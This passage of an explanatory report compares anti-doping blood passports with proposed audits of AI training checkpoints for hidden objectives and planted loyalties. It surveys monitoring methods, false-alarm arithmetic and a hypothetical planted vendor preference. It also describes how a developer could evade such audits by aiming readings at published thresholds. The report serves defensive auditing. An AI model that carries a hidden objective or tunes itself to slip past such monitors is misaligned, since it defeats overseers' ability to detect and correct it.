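| 9 g/L | 16% | 4% |
| 15 g/L | 58% | 28% |
| 20 g/L | 88% | 66% |

A clean athlete who gives ten samples in a year has about a 10% chance that at least one value falls outside a 99% range by luck, and about a 1% chance with a 99.9% range. But the wider range catches almost no small rises.

If doping continues, taking more samples has diminishing returns, because the model treats each new value as evidence of the athlete's normal level. After five samples that average 159, the model's estimate of the athlete's average has risen from 150 to about 154, the upper limit is near 168, and the chance that the next sample triggers a flag has dropped from 16% to 4%. Ashenden and colleagues cite a warning from Pierre-Edouard Sottas, who helped to develop the passport, that very frequent sampling substantially reduces sensitivity for this reason.

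### What the trials found

The cyclist trial described earlier found a sensitivity of 91.3% using fairly large doses, which Heuberger and colleagues chose in order to raise haemoglobin concentration by 10% to 15%. Two specialists at a doping laboratory judged graphs of each cyclist's blood values without knowing who had received EPO. They had samples from before, during and after the injections.

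The 91.3% includes cyclists whom the specialists rated only "suspicious". If only "positive" ratings count, one specialist caught 14 of the 23 (61%) and the other 15 (65%). Neither rated anyone on placebo "positive", though one rated a placebo profile "suspicious". The two gave the exact same rating to 39 of the 47 profiles. Both missed the same cyclist, whose values varied about as much as those of someone on placebo.

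In 2011, Ashenden and colleagues tested smaller doses of EPO on ten endurance-trained men. They chose a treatment meant to avoid large swings in the passport's markers, as an athlete trying to escape detection might. The total mass of haemoglobin in the men's bodies rose by about 10% on average, as much as two or three bags of transfused blood would add, though the rise was not statistically significant. The official passport software flagged none of the men during the treatment.

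A method that catches 26% of such cases would still miss all ten people about 5% of the time. Missing only two of 23, as happened in the cyclist trial, would be unlikely if the true sensitivity were below about 75%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two results, but the studies differed in more than dose.

Ashenden and colleagues used a 99.9% limit. Two of the men had sequences of results at the 99.88th and 99.87th percentiles, so a 99% limit would have flagged at least those two. To spare the volunteers several more weeks of tests, the researchers also took no samples after the treatment ended, when they expected the OFF-score to rise enough to trigger a flag. They analysed only one sample a month to keep the model from adapting to the rise, and one man dropped out before the last test.

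The study also had no control group, so it can't show how often the same procedure would flag untreated people. Its only flag was a false alarm, for a man who had not yet received any EPO. His OFF-score was 138, from 169 g/L of haemoglobin and only 0.26% reticulocytes. He may have had naturally few reticulocytes, or the instrument may have read slightly low, but correcting for the instrument's apparent error did not remove the flag.

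Clark, Woolford and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal changes in physiology and haematology in response to high- and micro-doses*, got the opposite result in a placebo-controlled trial. Eight people received high doses of EPO, eight received high doses followed by small ones, and eight received placebo. Everyone who took EPO had at least one suspicious value during treatment or in the weeks after. But they all started with high doses, so the trial can't show whether the passport would catch someone who had taken only small ones.

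The passport can reveal a drug's effect after the drug itself has gone, but the effect of a small dose is harder to tell from normal variation. Two recent reviews can therefore both be right, even though they seem to disagree. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* credits the passport with making anti-doping tests more sensitive to small doses, while *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* says that small doses make the passport less sensitive.

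### Markers that respond more strongly

A more sensitive marker can improve detection more than a tighter range can. A dose is much easier to detect if it changes a marker by four times its normal variation than if it raises haemoglobin by less than twice its normal variation. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of increased red-cell production in RNA, the molecules cells make when they use their genes.

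*Validation of whole-blood transcriptome signature during microdose recombinant human erythropoietin (rHuEpo) administration* (2017) reports a test of 45 such markers in 14 trained people. The activity of nine genes, including ALAS2, changed during and after treatment with small doses. The activity of another of the nine also changed immediately after exercise, so a tester would need to know whether the athlete had exercised just before giving blood.

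Loria, Breenfeldt Andersen and colleagues (2024) tested ALAS2 and a second gene, CA1, in a larger randomised trial, reported in *mRNA biomarkers sensitive and specific to micro-dose erythropoietin treatment at sea level*. They measured both genes in drops of blood dried on paper, which are cheaper to collect than ordinary samples. According to Cyclingnews, the 39 participants trained both at sea level and at altitude, and received either small doses of EPO or placebo during each stay. The activity of the two genes rose by up to 300% and 200%. An investigator who didn't know who had received EPO interpreted the results with 92% sensitivity.

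This is the best evidence that a passport-like method can detect small doses, but it doesn't mean that the present passport can, because the present passport uses other markers. The dosing in the trial also wasn't designed to keep these two genes steady, whereas the treatment in the study by Ashenden and colleagues took the passport's markers into account. An athlete who knew about the new markers might change their doping to account for them.

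### Altitude and illness can look like doping

At altitude, the air supplies less oxygen, so the body makes more of its own EPO. *Altitude and Erythropoietin* (Saugy, Schmoutz and Botrè, 2022) compared studies of altitude with studies of injected EPO. On average, injections changed haemoglobin concentration and reticulocytes 1.7 times as much as altitude did, and haemoglobin mass four times as much. But the effects of small doses were "hardly distinguishable" from those of altitude.

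To compare stays of different lengths and heights, researchers use kilometre-hours:

exposure = altitude in metres / 1,000 × hours spent there

In one group of 14 runners who spent 27 days at 2,800 metres, an exposure of about 1,800 kilometre-hours, 64% had abnormal passport markers. Among the studies listed by Saugy and colleagues that report this share, it ranged from 8% to 64%. A passport's false-alarm rate at sea level is therefore a poor guide to its rate for athletes who train in the mountains.

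It is hard to choose a fixed amount by which to widen the range after a stay at altitude. Dragčević and colleagues list three broad bands of altitude among the model's inputs. But Laura Lewis, science director of the US Anti-Doping Agency, told Cyclingnews that specialists had tried to add a more formal altitude factor and decided there were too many variables. She has seen elite athletes respond to one training camp and not to the next. Illness, stress, diet and iron levels all seem to make a difference.

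Officials instead ask athletes about recent altitude exposure when collecting blood, and leave experts to take the answers into account. This works less well when the answers are incomplete. An athlete may report living at 2,000 metres without mentioning a tent that simulates 3,000 metres at night, and the experts will then expect too small a change. A dishonest athlete can also exploit the uncertainty. Lewis said there had been reports of athletes using EPO at altitude because they thought the altitude would explain their results.

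New markers have handled altitude better. In the trial by Loria and colleagues, altitude did not confuse the interpretation, and it affected their two genes less than it affected the passport's own markers. If others confirm this, the finding will matter more than any correction to the range, because testers won't have to rely on the athlete's account.

Illness and medical treatment can also cause blood changes that look like doping. An athlete who loses blood in an operation will have less haemoglobin and then more reticulocytes as the body replaces the blood, much like someone who has blood removed for a later transfusion. Athletes also report recent medical procedures on the form they fill in, and hospital records can support or contradict their answers. Some explanations have little evidence. For example, female athletes often attribute a drop in haemoglobin to heavy menstrual bleeding,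 but Dragčević and colleagues cite research that found the menstrual cycle has little effect on the blood passport.

*Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* (2021), a systematic review of these influences, nevertheless calls the passport "rather robust". That is fair for large doses in athletes whose circumstances are well documented, but too generous for small doses at altitude, where doping can cause no bigger a change than the altitude itself.

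### A baseline recorded after doping began

The adaptive model treats the athlete's earlier values as clean, so if the athlete was already doping, the personal range shifts toward the doped values. Suppose an athlete's haemoglobin naturally averages 150 g/L, but doping has already raised the average to 159 before the first sample. After five samples that average 159, the range is about 144 to 172. The athlete can continue doping at the same level with almost no risk of a flag for high haemoglobin.

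The starting values from other athletes offer some protection against a false baseline, but it fades as samples are added. In this example, they make up 28% of the estimate after one sample and 7% after five. Giving them more weight would strengthen the protection, but it would also bring back the weakness of a single limit for everyone.

The athlete may become easier to catch after they stop doping. Their natural haemoglobin value of 150 is well below their false average, although still inside the range. A single clean sample has about a 13% chance of being flagged for low haemoglobin. Several samples in a row would reveal more, as would the OFF-score in the weeks after the doping ends. Testers therefore learn most from samples taken when an athlete might have stopped. They can't know those times in advance, so unannounced tests throughout the year give them the best chance.

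Berthelot and colleagues offer a way to examine a whole series without deciding which part is the clean baseline. Their method compares every possible run of consecutive samples with the rest. For a run of length a in a series of n samples, it calculates

|average inside the run − average outside it| / ( s × √(1/a + 1/(n − a)) )

where s is the typical variation within the two parts. It then takes the largest result. Because the method tries many runs, some will look unusual by chance, so a computer simulation sets a higher limit than a single planned comparison would need.

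If an athlete gives five samples averaging 159 g/L and five averaging 150 g/L, and s is 5, the result for that split is 2.8. With ten samples of each, it is 4.0. A longer history therefore makes a change of 9 g/L much easier to find, even if no single value is outside the athlete's range.

Berthelot and colleagues applied the method to 3,936 professional footballers and 1,683 cyclists. For ferritin, a protein that stores iron, and IGF-1, a growth factor, it marked more than three times as many series as expected by chance. This shows that sustained shifts are common in real athletes, but it doesn't show what caused them. The method also can't determine whether the higher or lower part of a series is the athlete's natural level. If the athlete doped steadily throughout, the series contains no shift to detect.

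### One change can hide another

A combined score can stay the same while its parts change. If haemoglobin rises from 150 to 160 g/L and reticulocytes rise from 1% to 1.36%, the OFF-score stays at 90. Something similar happened in the study by Ashenden and colleagues, where the average score fell from 108 to 101 early in the treatment because reticulocytes had risen more than haemoglobin. A model that tracks the parts as well as the score can detect this, but under the rules at the time, a change in reticulocytes alone couldn't make a profile abnormal.

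Changes in the volume of plasma, the liquid part of blood, cause a similar problem. Haemoglobin concentration is the amount of haemoglobin divided by the volume of blood. An athlete with 900 g of haemoglobin in 6 litres of blood has a concentration of 150 g/L. If hard racing adds 0.4 litres of plasma, the concentration falls to 141 g/L. If the athlete has also gained 60 g of haemoglobin through doping, the concentration is still 150 g/L, and the passport shows no change.

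Lewis saw how strong this effect can be at the 2013 Tour of Qinghai Lake in China, a cycling race with a climb to more than 4,100 metres. She expected the altitude to raise the riders' haemoglobin concentration. Instead, it dropped in every rider because their plasma had expanded, and the same happened in a team that lived at that altitude. She now thinks that changes in plasma volume may distort passport readings more than altitude does, at least in cyclists who race for many days.

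Better timing removes only part of the problem. Athletes have to wait after exercise before they give blood, so that short-term changes can settle. Sport Resolutions (2026) reports that WADA shortened this wait from two hours to one, starting in April 2026. Neither wait would undo the plasma expansion that builds up over days of racing.

Researchers can also estimate plasma volume from other substances in the blood and correct the athlete's range. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* describes tests in elite athletes where this method separated real changes in red-cell production from dilution caused by exercise or altitude. Lewis's group tried it in 2020 at the Tour Down Under, an Australian race, and she said it predicted the changes in plasma very well. The method requires another tube of blood, and researchers have yet to show that it works reliably outside such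 studies.

Measuring haemoglobin mass would avoid the problem, because adding plasma doesn't change the total amount of haemoglobin. Humberstone, in *Confounders of haemoglobin mass in athletes*, writes that this could make the passport more sensitive, but that others doubt whether the measurement is suitable. The athlete has to breathe in a small amount of carbon monoxide. In the study by Ashenden and colleagues, each measurement had a typical error of 2.8%, so the difference between two measurements has an error of about 4% and a 99% range of about ±10%. Even with this marker, the average rise in that study would have been right at the top of that range.

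## Build a baseline from checkpoints and set the alarm threshold

A model passport would compare a model with its own history, as the athlete passport does. The auditor would measure every checkpoint in the same way, learn how much each measurement normally changes during documented training, and investigate any checkpoint outside that range. Researchers have demonstrated several parts of this on small models, mostly with harmful behaviour that nobody had tried to hide. A complete passport that detects secret loyalties is still only a proposal. It could work like this:

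1. Before training starts, the auditor chooses the measures, prompts and settings, and measures the reference model.
2. The developer saves checkpoints at agreed steps and gives an outsider a hash of each, so that nobody can replace one later.
3. The auditor measures each checkpoint.
4. The auditor repeats the documented training several times with trusted data and measures those clean runs at the same steps.
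5. The auditor flags any checkpoint whose readings fall outside the range of the clean runs at that step.

Any concealed examples in the documented data would also be in the repeated runs, so the auditor should leave suspect datasets out of step 4.

### Choose the measures

The simplest measure is the size of the change in activations. Let h₀ be the reference model's average activations over a fixed set of prompts, and h_k the average at checkpoint k. Then

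size = ‖ h_k − h₀ ‖

A concept score measures how much of the change lies along a direction d that represents a chosen concept, such as honesty:

score = (h_k − h₀) · d

To find d, the auditor runs the reference model with instructions to be honest and with instructions to be dishonest, averages the activations for each, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1.

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The changes (2, 1, 5) and (4, 3, 2.2) both have a size of 5.5, but the first has a score of 2.0 and the second has a score of 4.8. An auditor who recorded only the size would miss this difference.

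The passport could also include the main directions of each weight change and the words they decode to, in case a developer has hidden the objective from the activation measures.

A useful measure varies little when nothing is wrong. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* describes a cyclist whose haemoglobin concentration ranged from 122 to 144 g/L over a year, while total haemoglobin mass varied by only about 2% over seven months. A small rise would be much easier to notice in the mass than in the concentration.

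Measures also tend to move together, and a break in that pattern can be more informative than any single value. Berthelot and colleagues handle related blood markers with a distance that takes their correlation into account. In its simplest form, it is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

where x is the list of new readings, m the list of their normal averages, and C the table of their variances and covariances. Suppose two scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by 1.5, D² is 2.4, well below the 99% limit of 9.2. If one rises by 1.5 and the other falls by 1.5, D² is 45, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The method of Berthelot and colleagues needs at least two more observations than it has markers, so a passport with seven scores would need at least nine.

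### Trait scores and persona vectors

The closest published work to a model passport is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. They found the directions for these traits in the model before fine-tuning, then used 115 neutral prompts to score a checkpoint every ten training steps.

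They did this for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a program on runs from four datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven scores. They then tested it on three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The test included 217 dangerous checkpoints and 251 safe ones.

| What the program used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
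|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector, for evil | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (the model's error on its training data) | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The method compares a model's activations for answers that show a trait with its activations for answers that don't, then tracks how far fine-tuning moves the model along the resulting direction. In the version that Nghiem and colleagues tested, a single persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones.

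The program's miss rate depended heavily on the choice of concepts. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints with seven directions for qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9% with random directions. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would probably need directions for deference to particular people or companies, which these experiments did not include.

The program had also learned from labelled examples of dangerous training, which an auditor may lack. When Nghiem and colleagues removed most of those examples, the program missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also gave little early warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the bad behaviour crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Because the alarm usually came no earlier than the behaviour, it is of limited use against an objective that ordinary tests never reveal.

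All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. None came from the 12 runs that stayed safe, but with so few runs, the true rate of false alarms per run could still be as high as 22%.

### CANARY

An auditor who doesn't know what the concealed training looks like needs a method that learns only from clean models. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, describes one. It breaks the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models into features, using a small network trained on the original model. It discards the features that mainly reflect writing style, reconstructs the difference from the rest, and squares its length. The alarm rule is

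score > average of clean runs + 2 × SD of clean runs

Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical examples, 1% to 20% of which were harmful. CANARY separated the contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly at every percentage, while a method that relied on generated text detected no contamination below 7.5%. Training on a harmless legal persona did not raise CANARY's score. The score passed the alarm threshold at the first checkpoint of a training run with 5% harmful examples, and stayed below it throughout a clean run.

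The separation between clean and contaminated models barely increased when the dose grew twentyfold, from 3.28 SDs at 1% to 3.67 at 20%. Parekh calculates that the method could detect a dose of about 0.3%, but this assumes that the score rises in proportion to the dose, which these results don't support. The stated false-alarm rate of under 2.5% comes from the alarm rule, not from a count of clean runs.

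The method worked less well on a SmolLM2 model, where scores for clean models varied much more. At a dose of 5%, it scored a contaminated model higher than a clean one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similarly weak on the Qwen model when training could change only a small set of added weights. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, and every test required a trusted original model.

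### Ordinary training also moves the readings

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a less favourable picture of small doses. Kaplan fine-tuned the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 6,000 medical questions, varied the share of subtly harmful answers, and measured the seven traits with Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The power-seeking score is a percentage of the shift between training on correct answers and training on entirely harmful ones. The other columns show how much less often the model declined resources or influence it didn't need for its task.

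| Harmful share | Power-seeking score | Fall in good answers, reasoning off | Fall in good answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

These results are a strong argument for measuring activations. At a harmful share of 75%, the model's answers looked almost normal when it reasoned first, although its activations had moved most of the way. A passport also has to record the settings, because an auditor who measured behaviour with reasoning on at one checkpoint and off at the next could mistake the change of setting for a change in the model.

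But training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking score about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making the model behave worse on this test. Two runs on the same data with different random starting points differed by 16% of the full shift from harmful content. A 25% share of harmful content produced only 20% of that shift, and a 7.5% share had no visible effect on the score.

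Anti-doping testers face a similar but easier problem with altitude training. On average, EPO injections change an athlete's blood more than altitude does, whereas in Kaplan's experiment even undiluted harmful training moved the score only half as far as ordinary training had.

An auditor can partly correct for ordinary training by predicting its effect. Saugy and colleagues found that altitude exposure, measured in kilometre-hours, explained about 60% of the variation in the rise in haemoglobin concentration. The amount and type of documented training might similarly predict much of a model's drift. A matched control is more precise. Nghiem and colleagues trained some models on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and others on harmless answers to the same questions. In the Llama model, the harmless training moved the seven scores 72% as far as the dangerous training did,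 but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. The seven scores together distinguished the two kinds of training much better than the overall size of the change did.

### Learn the normal range from clean runs

The adaptive model for athletes starts with values from comparable athletes. No large population of comparable clean AI models exists, and AI models differ from one another far more than athletes do. The typical size of the activations varied about eightyfold among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied. A detector calibrated on those models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. After they recalibrated the detector on the Qwen model, it missed 16.4%.

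Repeated clean training runs can replace population data. If k clean runs have an average reading m and a standard deviation s at some step, the range for another clean run is m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k). The same formula would apply to an athlete's own samples.

| Clean runs | 99% range |
|---|---|
| 3 | m ± 11.5 s |
| 5 | m ± 5.0 s |
| 10 | m ± 3.4 s |
| 20 | m ± 2.9 s |

A baseline of three runs is almost useless, but ten runs are enough to detect a shift of four standard deviations. Repeating a short fine-tuning stage ten times may be affordable, but repeating a leading model's pre-training that often is not.

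Clean runs differ even when the developer tries to make them identical. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks (2026)* reports two runs of a 150-million-parameter model that used the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. These runs were 1.12 apart on the paper's measure of distance, while runs with different seeds were 1.41 apart.

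The best collection of repeated pre-training runs uses models much smaller than commercial ones. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, in *PolyPythias*. The runs followed similar paths. The models' internal representations changed fastest early in training and later settled, so a change that is normal at an early step could be abnormal at a late one. The auditor should therefore compare checkpoints at the same step.

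Two of the 50 runs were outliers, with final test scores more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. The researchers also summarised the weights at each checkpoint with simple statistics, such as their overall size and variance. A program used these statistics to sort the checkpoints into five typical states, and the two outliers departed from the usual sequence of states well before their test scores fell. Programs fitted to models with 31 to 160 million parameters also identified the outliers among the largest models.

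This suggests an auditor might learn part of the normal range from smaller, cheaper models. But van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably. The outliers had also become unstable during training, which is a much cruder fault than a hidden objective.

Doping research offers some support for comparing a model with an expected path instead of a flat average. *Performance Anomaly Detection in Athletics* (Madukoma and Mitra, 2026) used eight methods to screen competition results for signs of doping. Methods that compared an athlete with an expected career path gave the best balance between catching sanctioned athletes and limiting false alarms.

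### Repeated checks produce false alarms

If each check of a clean model has a false-alarm rate a, then over n independent checks:

Chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^n

If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, twenty checks have an 18% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The PolyPythias runs have 154 checkpoints each, and checking all of them would raise that chance to 79%. Checking several measures at each checkpoint would raise it further.

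To keep the total false-alarm rate for 20 checks at 1%, the auditor has to reduce the rate per check to about 0.05%. If readings follow a normal distribution and only a rise can trigger the alarm, this raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.3 standard deviations above the average. A hidden objective that raises the reading by two standard deviations then has a 10% chance of triggering any one check, instead of 37%.

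Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer an alternative that lets the auditor keep testing without fixing the number of prompts in advance. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, that the current model differs from a fixed reference. The stake W changes as follows:

W_new = W_old × [ 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) ] / e^ε

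Here b and b′ are behaviour scores for the reference and the current model, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts how to bet. The tolerance ε is the amount of change the auditor will accept. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm goes off when the stake reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the difference between the models is within the tolerance, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues.

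With ε = 0, a bet that gains 20% multiplies the stake by 1.2, so 17 such wins in a row would turn a stake of 1 into about 22. If the models are the same, losses cancel the gains on average, and a 20% win followed by a 20% loss would leave 0.96 of the stake. In tests on models whose safety training the researchers had removed, the method detected even the least changed Llama versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

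Richter and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' answers. In principle, an auditor could use passport readings instead and carry one stake from checkpoint to checkpoint, so that the 5% limit covered the whole training run. The tolerance would have to allow for the changes caused by ordinary training, because even a clean checkpoint differs from the reference.

### Most alarms may be false when hidden objectives are rare

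Imagine 10,000 models, of which 1% have a hidden objective. An audit with a sensitivity of 58%, the best average result on AuditBench, would catch 58 of the 100 affected models. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag 495 clean ones, so an alarm would be right about 10% of the time. At a rate of 1%, it would flag 99 clean models, and an alarm would be right 37% of the time. In general:

Chance that an alarm is right = p × r / [ p × r + (1 − p) × a ]

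where p is the share of affected models, r the sensitivity and a the false-alarm rate.

| Affected models | Sensitivity | Alarm is right, at 5% false alarms | Alarm is right, at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 10% | 37% |
| 1% | 22% | 4% | 18% |
| 10% | 58% | 56% | 87% |
| 10% | 22% | 33% | 71% |

The 22% is the average success rate on the hardest AuditBench models. The 10% row might suit a company that already has reason to suspect an insider. Nobody knows the real share of affected models, so an auditor should calculate the result for several possible shares.

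Repeated checks make the problem worse. If a clean model has an 18% chance of triggering an alarm during training and 1% of models are affected, an alarm would be right only about 5% of the time, even if the audit caught every affected model.

Madukoma and Mitra's athletics database covers 214,914 athletes, of whom 60 had public sanctions that the researchers could match. Even a screen that wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would produce about 2,150 false alarms. Some of those athletes may have doped without being caught, which also makes the false-alarm rate hard to measure in sport. With models, an auditor can train clean ones and count how many the screen flags.

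In a real audit, a stricter limit lowers sensitivity, which the table holds constant. If a hidden objective raises a reading by two standard deviations, a limit with a 5% false alarm rate catches it 64% of the time. Sensitivity falls to 37% at a 1% false alarm rate and 14% at 0.1%. If 1% of models are affected, an alarm would be right 11%, 27% and 58% of the time, respectively. An auditor with time for follow-up tests can accept a looser limit, but one who would have to stop an expensive training run after every alarm probably can't.

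### Slow change and fixed references

A hidden objective may also shift a reading by a small but lasting amount, such as half a standard deviation. With a limit at 2.3 standard deviations, each check has only about a 3% chance of flagging this shift. But the average of 25 independent readings has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 standard deviations, so the shift is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 standard errors from the normal average. The average has about a 57% chance of crossing a 1% limit. With 100 readings, the shift is five standard errors from the normal average and almost certain to be detected.

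This assumes the auditor knows the normal average exactly. If the auditor estimated it from only 25 clean readings, the uncertainties would combine and the shift would be about 1.8 standard errors from normal. A passport therefore needs a long clean baseline as well as many new readings.

Developers already use something similar to keep training stable. *K2-V2 (2025)*, which documents an openly released language model, describes a monitor that checks training loss over a sliding window, with one threshold for a sustained rise and another for the peak. This helps distinguish lasting problems from temporary noise. A passport could likewise have one limit for a sudden jump and a tighter one for the average over many checkpoints. Training loss would be a poor measure to use, since it missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints in the test by Nghiem and colleagues.

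A baseline that keeps updating can hide a slow change. If a reading rises by 0.1 standard deviations at each checkpoint and the auditor compares it with the average of the previous five, the difference never exceeds 0.3 standard deviations, however far the reading drifts.

| Checkpoints since the start | Distance from the previous five | Distance from a fixed early reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 SD | 0.5 SD |
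| 20 | 0.3 SD | 2.0 SD |
| 40 | 0.3 SD | 4.0 SD |

The moving comparison would never trigger an alarm. The auditor should keep it to catch sudden changes, but should also measure the distance from a fixed early checkpoint. Legitimate training also moves the model away from that checkpoint, so the auditor should look at how much further the model has moved than the clean runs had by the same step. If the developer changes the training plan for a good reason, the auditor can add a new reference checkpoint but should keep the old one.

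A fixed reference helps only if it comes from a model that isn't already misaligned. When Nghiem and colleagues tried their monitor on training that started from a misaligned model, it failed to detect the misalignment, and recalibrating it did not restore a reliable balance between misses and false alarms.

### More measurements are not always more evidence

The calculation with 25 readings requires them to be independent, and readings from neighbouring checkpoints usually aren't. If the correlation between consecutive readings is ρ and it fades steadily with distance, n readings contain about as much information as

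n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 25 checkpoints are worth about three. The half-standard-deviation shift is then only about 0.8 standard errors out, and an auditor who ignored the correlation would be far too confident.

Measuring one checkpoint thousands of times removes only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. In Kaplan's experiment, choosing different prompts changed the internal readings by 1% to 3% of the full shift, while repeating the training changed some of them by about 20%. An auditor can use more clean runs to estimate the variation from repeated training, and can average some of it out by repeating the suspect training with different seeds.

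Behaviour tests have a similar problem. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings, and because the answers were related, the variance of some comparisons was up to three times what independent answers would have given. Kaplan therefore treated each question, rather than each wording, as the unit of evidence. Measuring the same checkpoint twice is a useful preliminary check. If the two results differ by more than the stated error, the stated error is too small.

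Berthelot and colleagues could treat footballers' blood samples as independent because they were about six months apart. An auditor can also space checkpoints further apart in training steps and estimate the remaining correlation from the clean runs. Correlation also makes the 18% figure for 20 checks too high, because false alarms tend to cluster. The most direct solution is to apply the complete alarm rule to whole clean runs and count how many trigger it at least once.

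### Secret or published thresholds

Cross-country skiers kept their blood values under a published limit, and a developer could similarly keep a model's measurements under a published alarm threshold. The developer can measure its own checkpoints privately, as often as it likes, before an audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that training aimed at a particular comparison method can defeat it, which is a good reason to keep part of the audit secret.

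Keeping only the threshold secret offers little protection, because a developer that knows the measures can aim for the middle of the clean range. Secret prompts may not help much either. Kaplan's readings hardly changed with the choice of prompts, so a developer could estimate the auditor's result with its own prompts. Concealing which concepts, layers and comparison methods the audit includes would help more, because the developer can't easily calculate a reading for a measure it doesn't know about.

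Secrecy has drawbacks, however. Other researchers can't check the error rates of a secret test, and a developer accused on the basis of one can't properly contest the result. An auditor could also move a secret limit after seeing the readings, to protect a client or to justify a suspicion. And each audit may reveal something about the method, especially if it runs on the developer's computers.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the general method, the rule for setting limits and the error rates on planted and clean models, but keep some of the measures secret. Before taking any readings, the auditor would give an independent body a hash of the full list of measures and limits. The auditor could later show that body the list without disclosing the secret measures to the developer. Researchers don't seem to have measured how much this secrecy improves detection. A blind test could measure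 this by having two teams build planted models, with one team given the full list of measures and the other only the published part.

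## Decide what follows an alarm

An alarm from a model comparison shows that training strengthened something, such as a group of words or a direction in the activations, but not that anyone intended this or that the model acts on it. Before deciding what to do, the auditor has to find out whether the model behaves differently, which data caused the difference, and who added that data.

### The order of the follow-up

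The auditor should first secure copies of the weights and records, then:

1. Repeat the measurement with a method that needs different evidence, such as a weight comparison after Diff Mining. An alarm from one method alone may come from the choice of prompts, although the developer may also have hidden the objective from the other method.
2. Compare the suspect with a control model trained on the same subject without favouritism.
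3. Test the model's behaviour on the suspected subject, varying who is asking and why.
4. Trace the data responsible by training copies that each leave out one dataset.
5. Question the developer. This comes last because the questions reveal what the auditor has found, and a guilty insider could use the warning to prepare a story.

In a hypothetical case, a developer fine-tunes an assistant that helps organisations choose suppliers. The auditor's first readout, a list of words from Diff Mining, ranks "Halvern", a fictional data-storage company, fourth. A weight comparison ranks it seventh.

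The training record lists 9,000 pages of product manuals from Halvern, a customer of the developer, which could innocently explain the readout. The auditor trains a control model on those manuals, and "Halvern" comes third on the control's list. The manuals are therefore enough to explain the readout, but there could still be a second cause. To look for one, the auditor asks both models to recommend a storage supplier, in 200 requests from private firms and 200 from public authorities.

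| Who asks | Suspect recommends Halvern | Control recommends Halvern |
|---|---|---|
| Private firms | 22% | 20% |
| Public authorities | 61% | 21% |

The gap for private firms could easily be due to chance. The gap for public authorities is 40 points, with a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it.

The auditor then trains copies of the model, leaving out a different dataset each time. The preference disappears when the auditor leaves out 40,000 conversations supplied by a contractor. In 600 of them, an official asks for advice and the assistant recommends Halvern.

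Now the auditor questions the developer, who replies that the conversations come from a trial with a city whose rules allowed only Halvern. The contract and the original files confirm the trial but account for only 140 of the 600 conversations. According to the upload log, one employee's account added the other 460 two days before training.

The auditor can be nearly certain that the model has an undisclosed preference, and can train a copy without the 460 conversations to check whether they caused it. The employee's intention is still unclear, because someone else may have used the account, or the employee may have copied the city's conversations to enlarge a small dataset. The auditor recommends that the developer hold the release, retrain from the last checkpoint before the contractor's data, and give the log to an investigator from outside the team. If the trial had accounted for all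 600 conversations, the developer would still have had to remove or disclose the preference, but nobody would have been accused.

### How sport reviews a suspicious passport

In sport, several people share these decisions. The passport software only raises the flag, which it does when a single value falls outside the athlete's 99% range or a sequence falls outside a 99.9% range, as Goldschmidt explains in *Demystifying the Athlete Biological Passport*.

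Under WADA's *Athlete Biological Passport Operating Guidelines* (2021), an athlete passport management unit based at a laboratory then sends the profile, without the athlete's name, to an expert. The expert classifies it as normal, suspicious, likely doping or likely medical condition. If the profile is suspicious, the unit recommends targeted tests. If the expert suspects doping, two more experts review the profile without seeing the first opinion. All three must agree, using the same data, before the case can continue.

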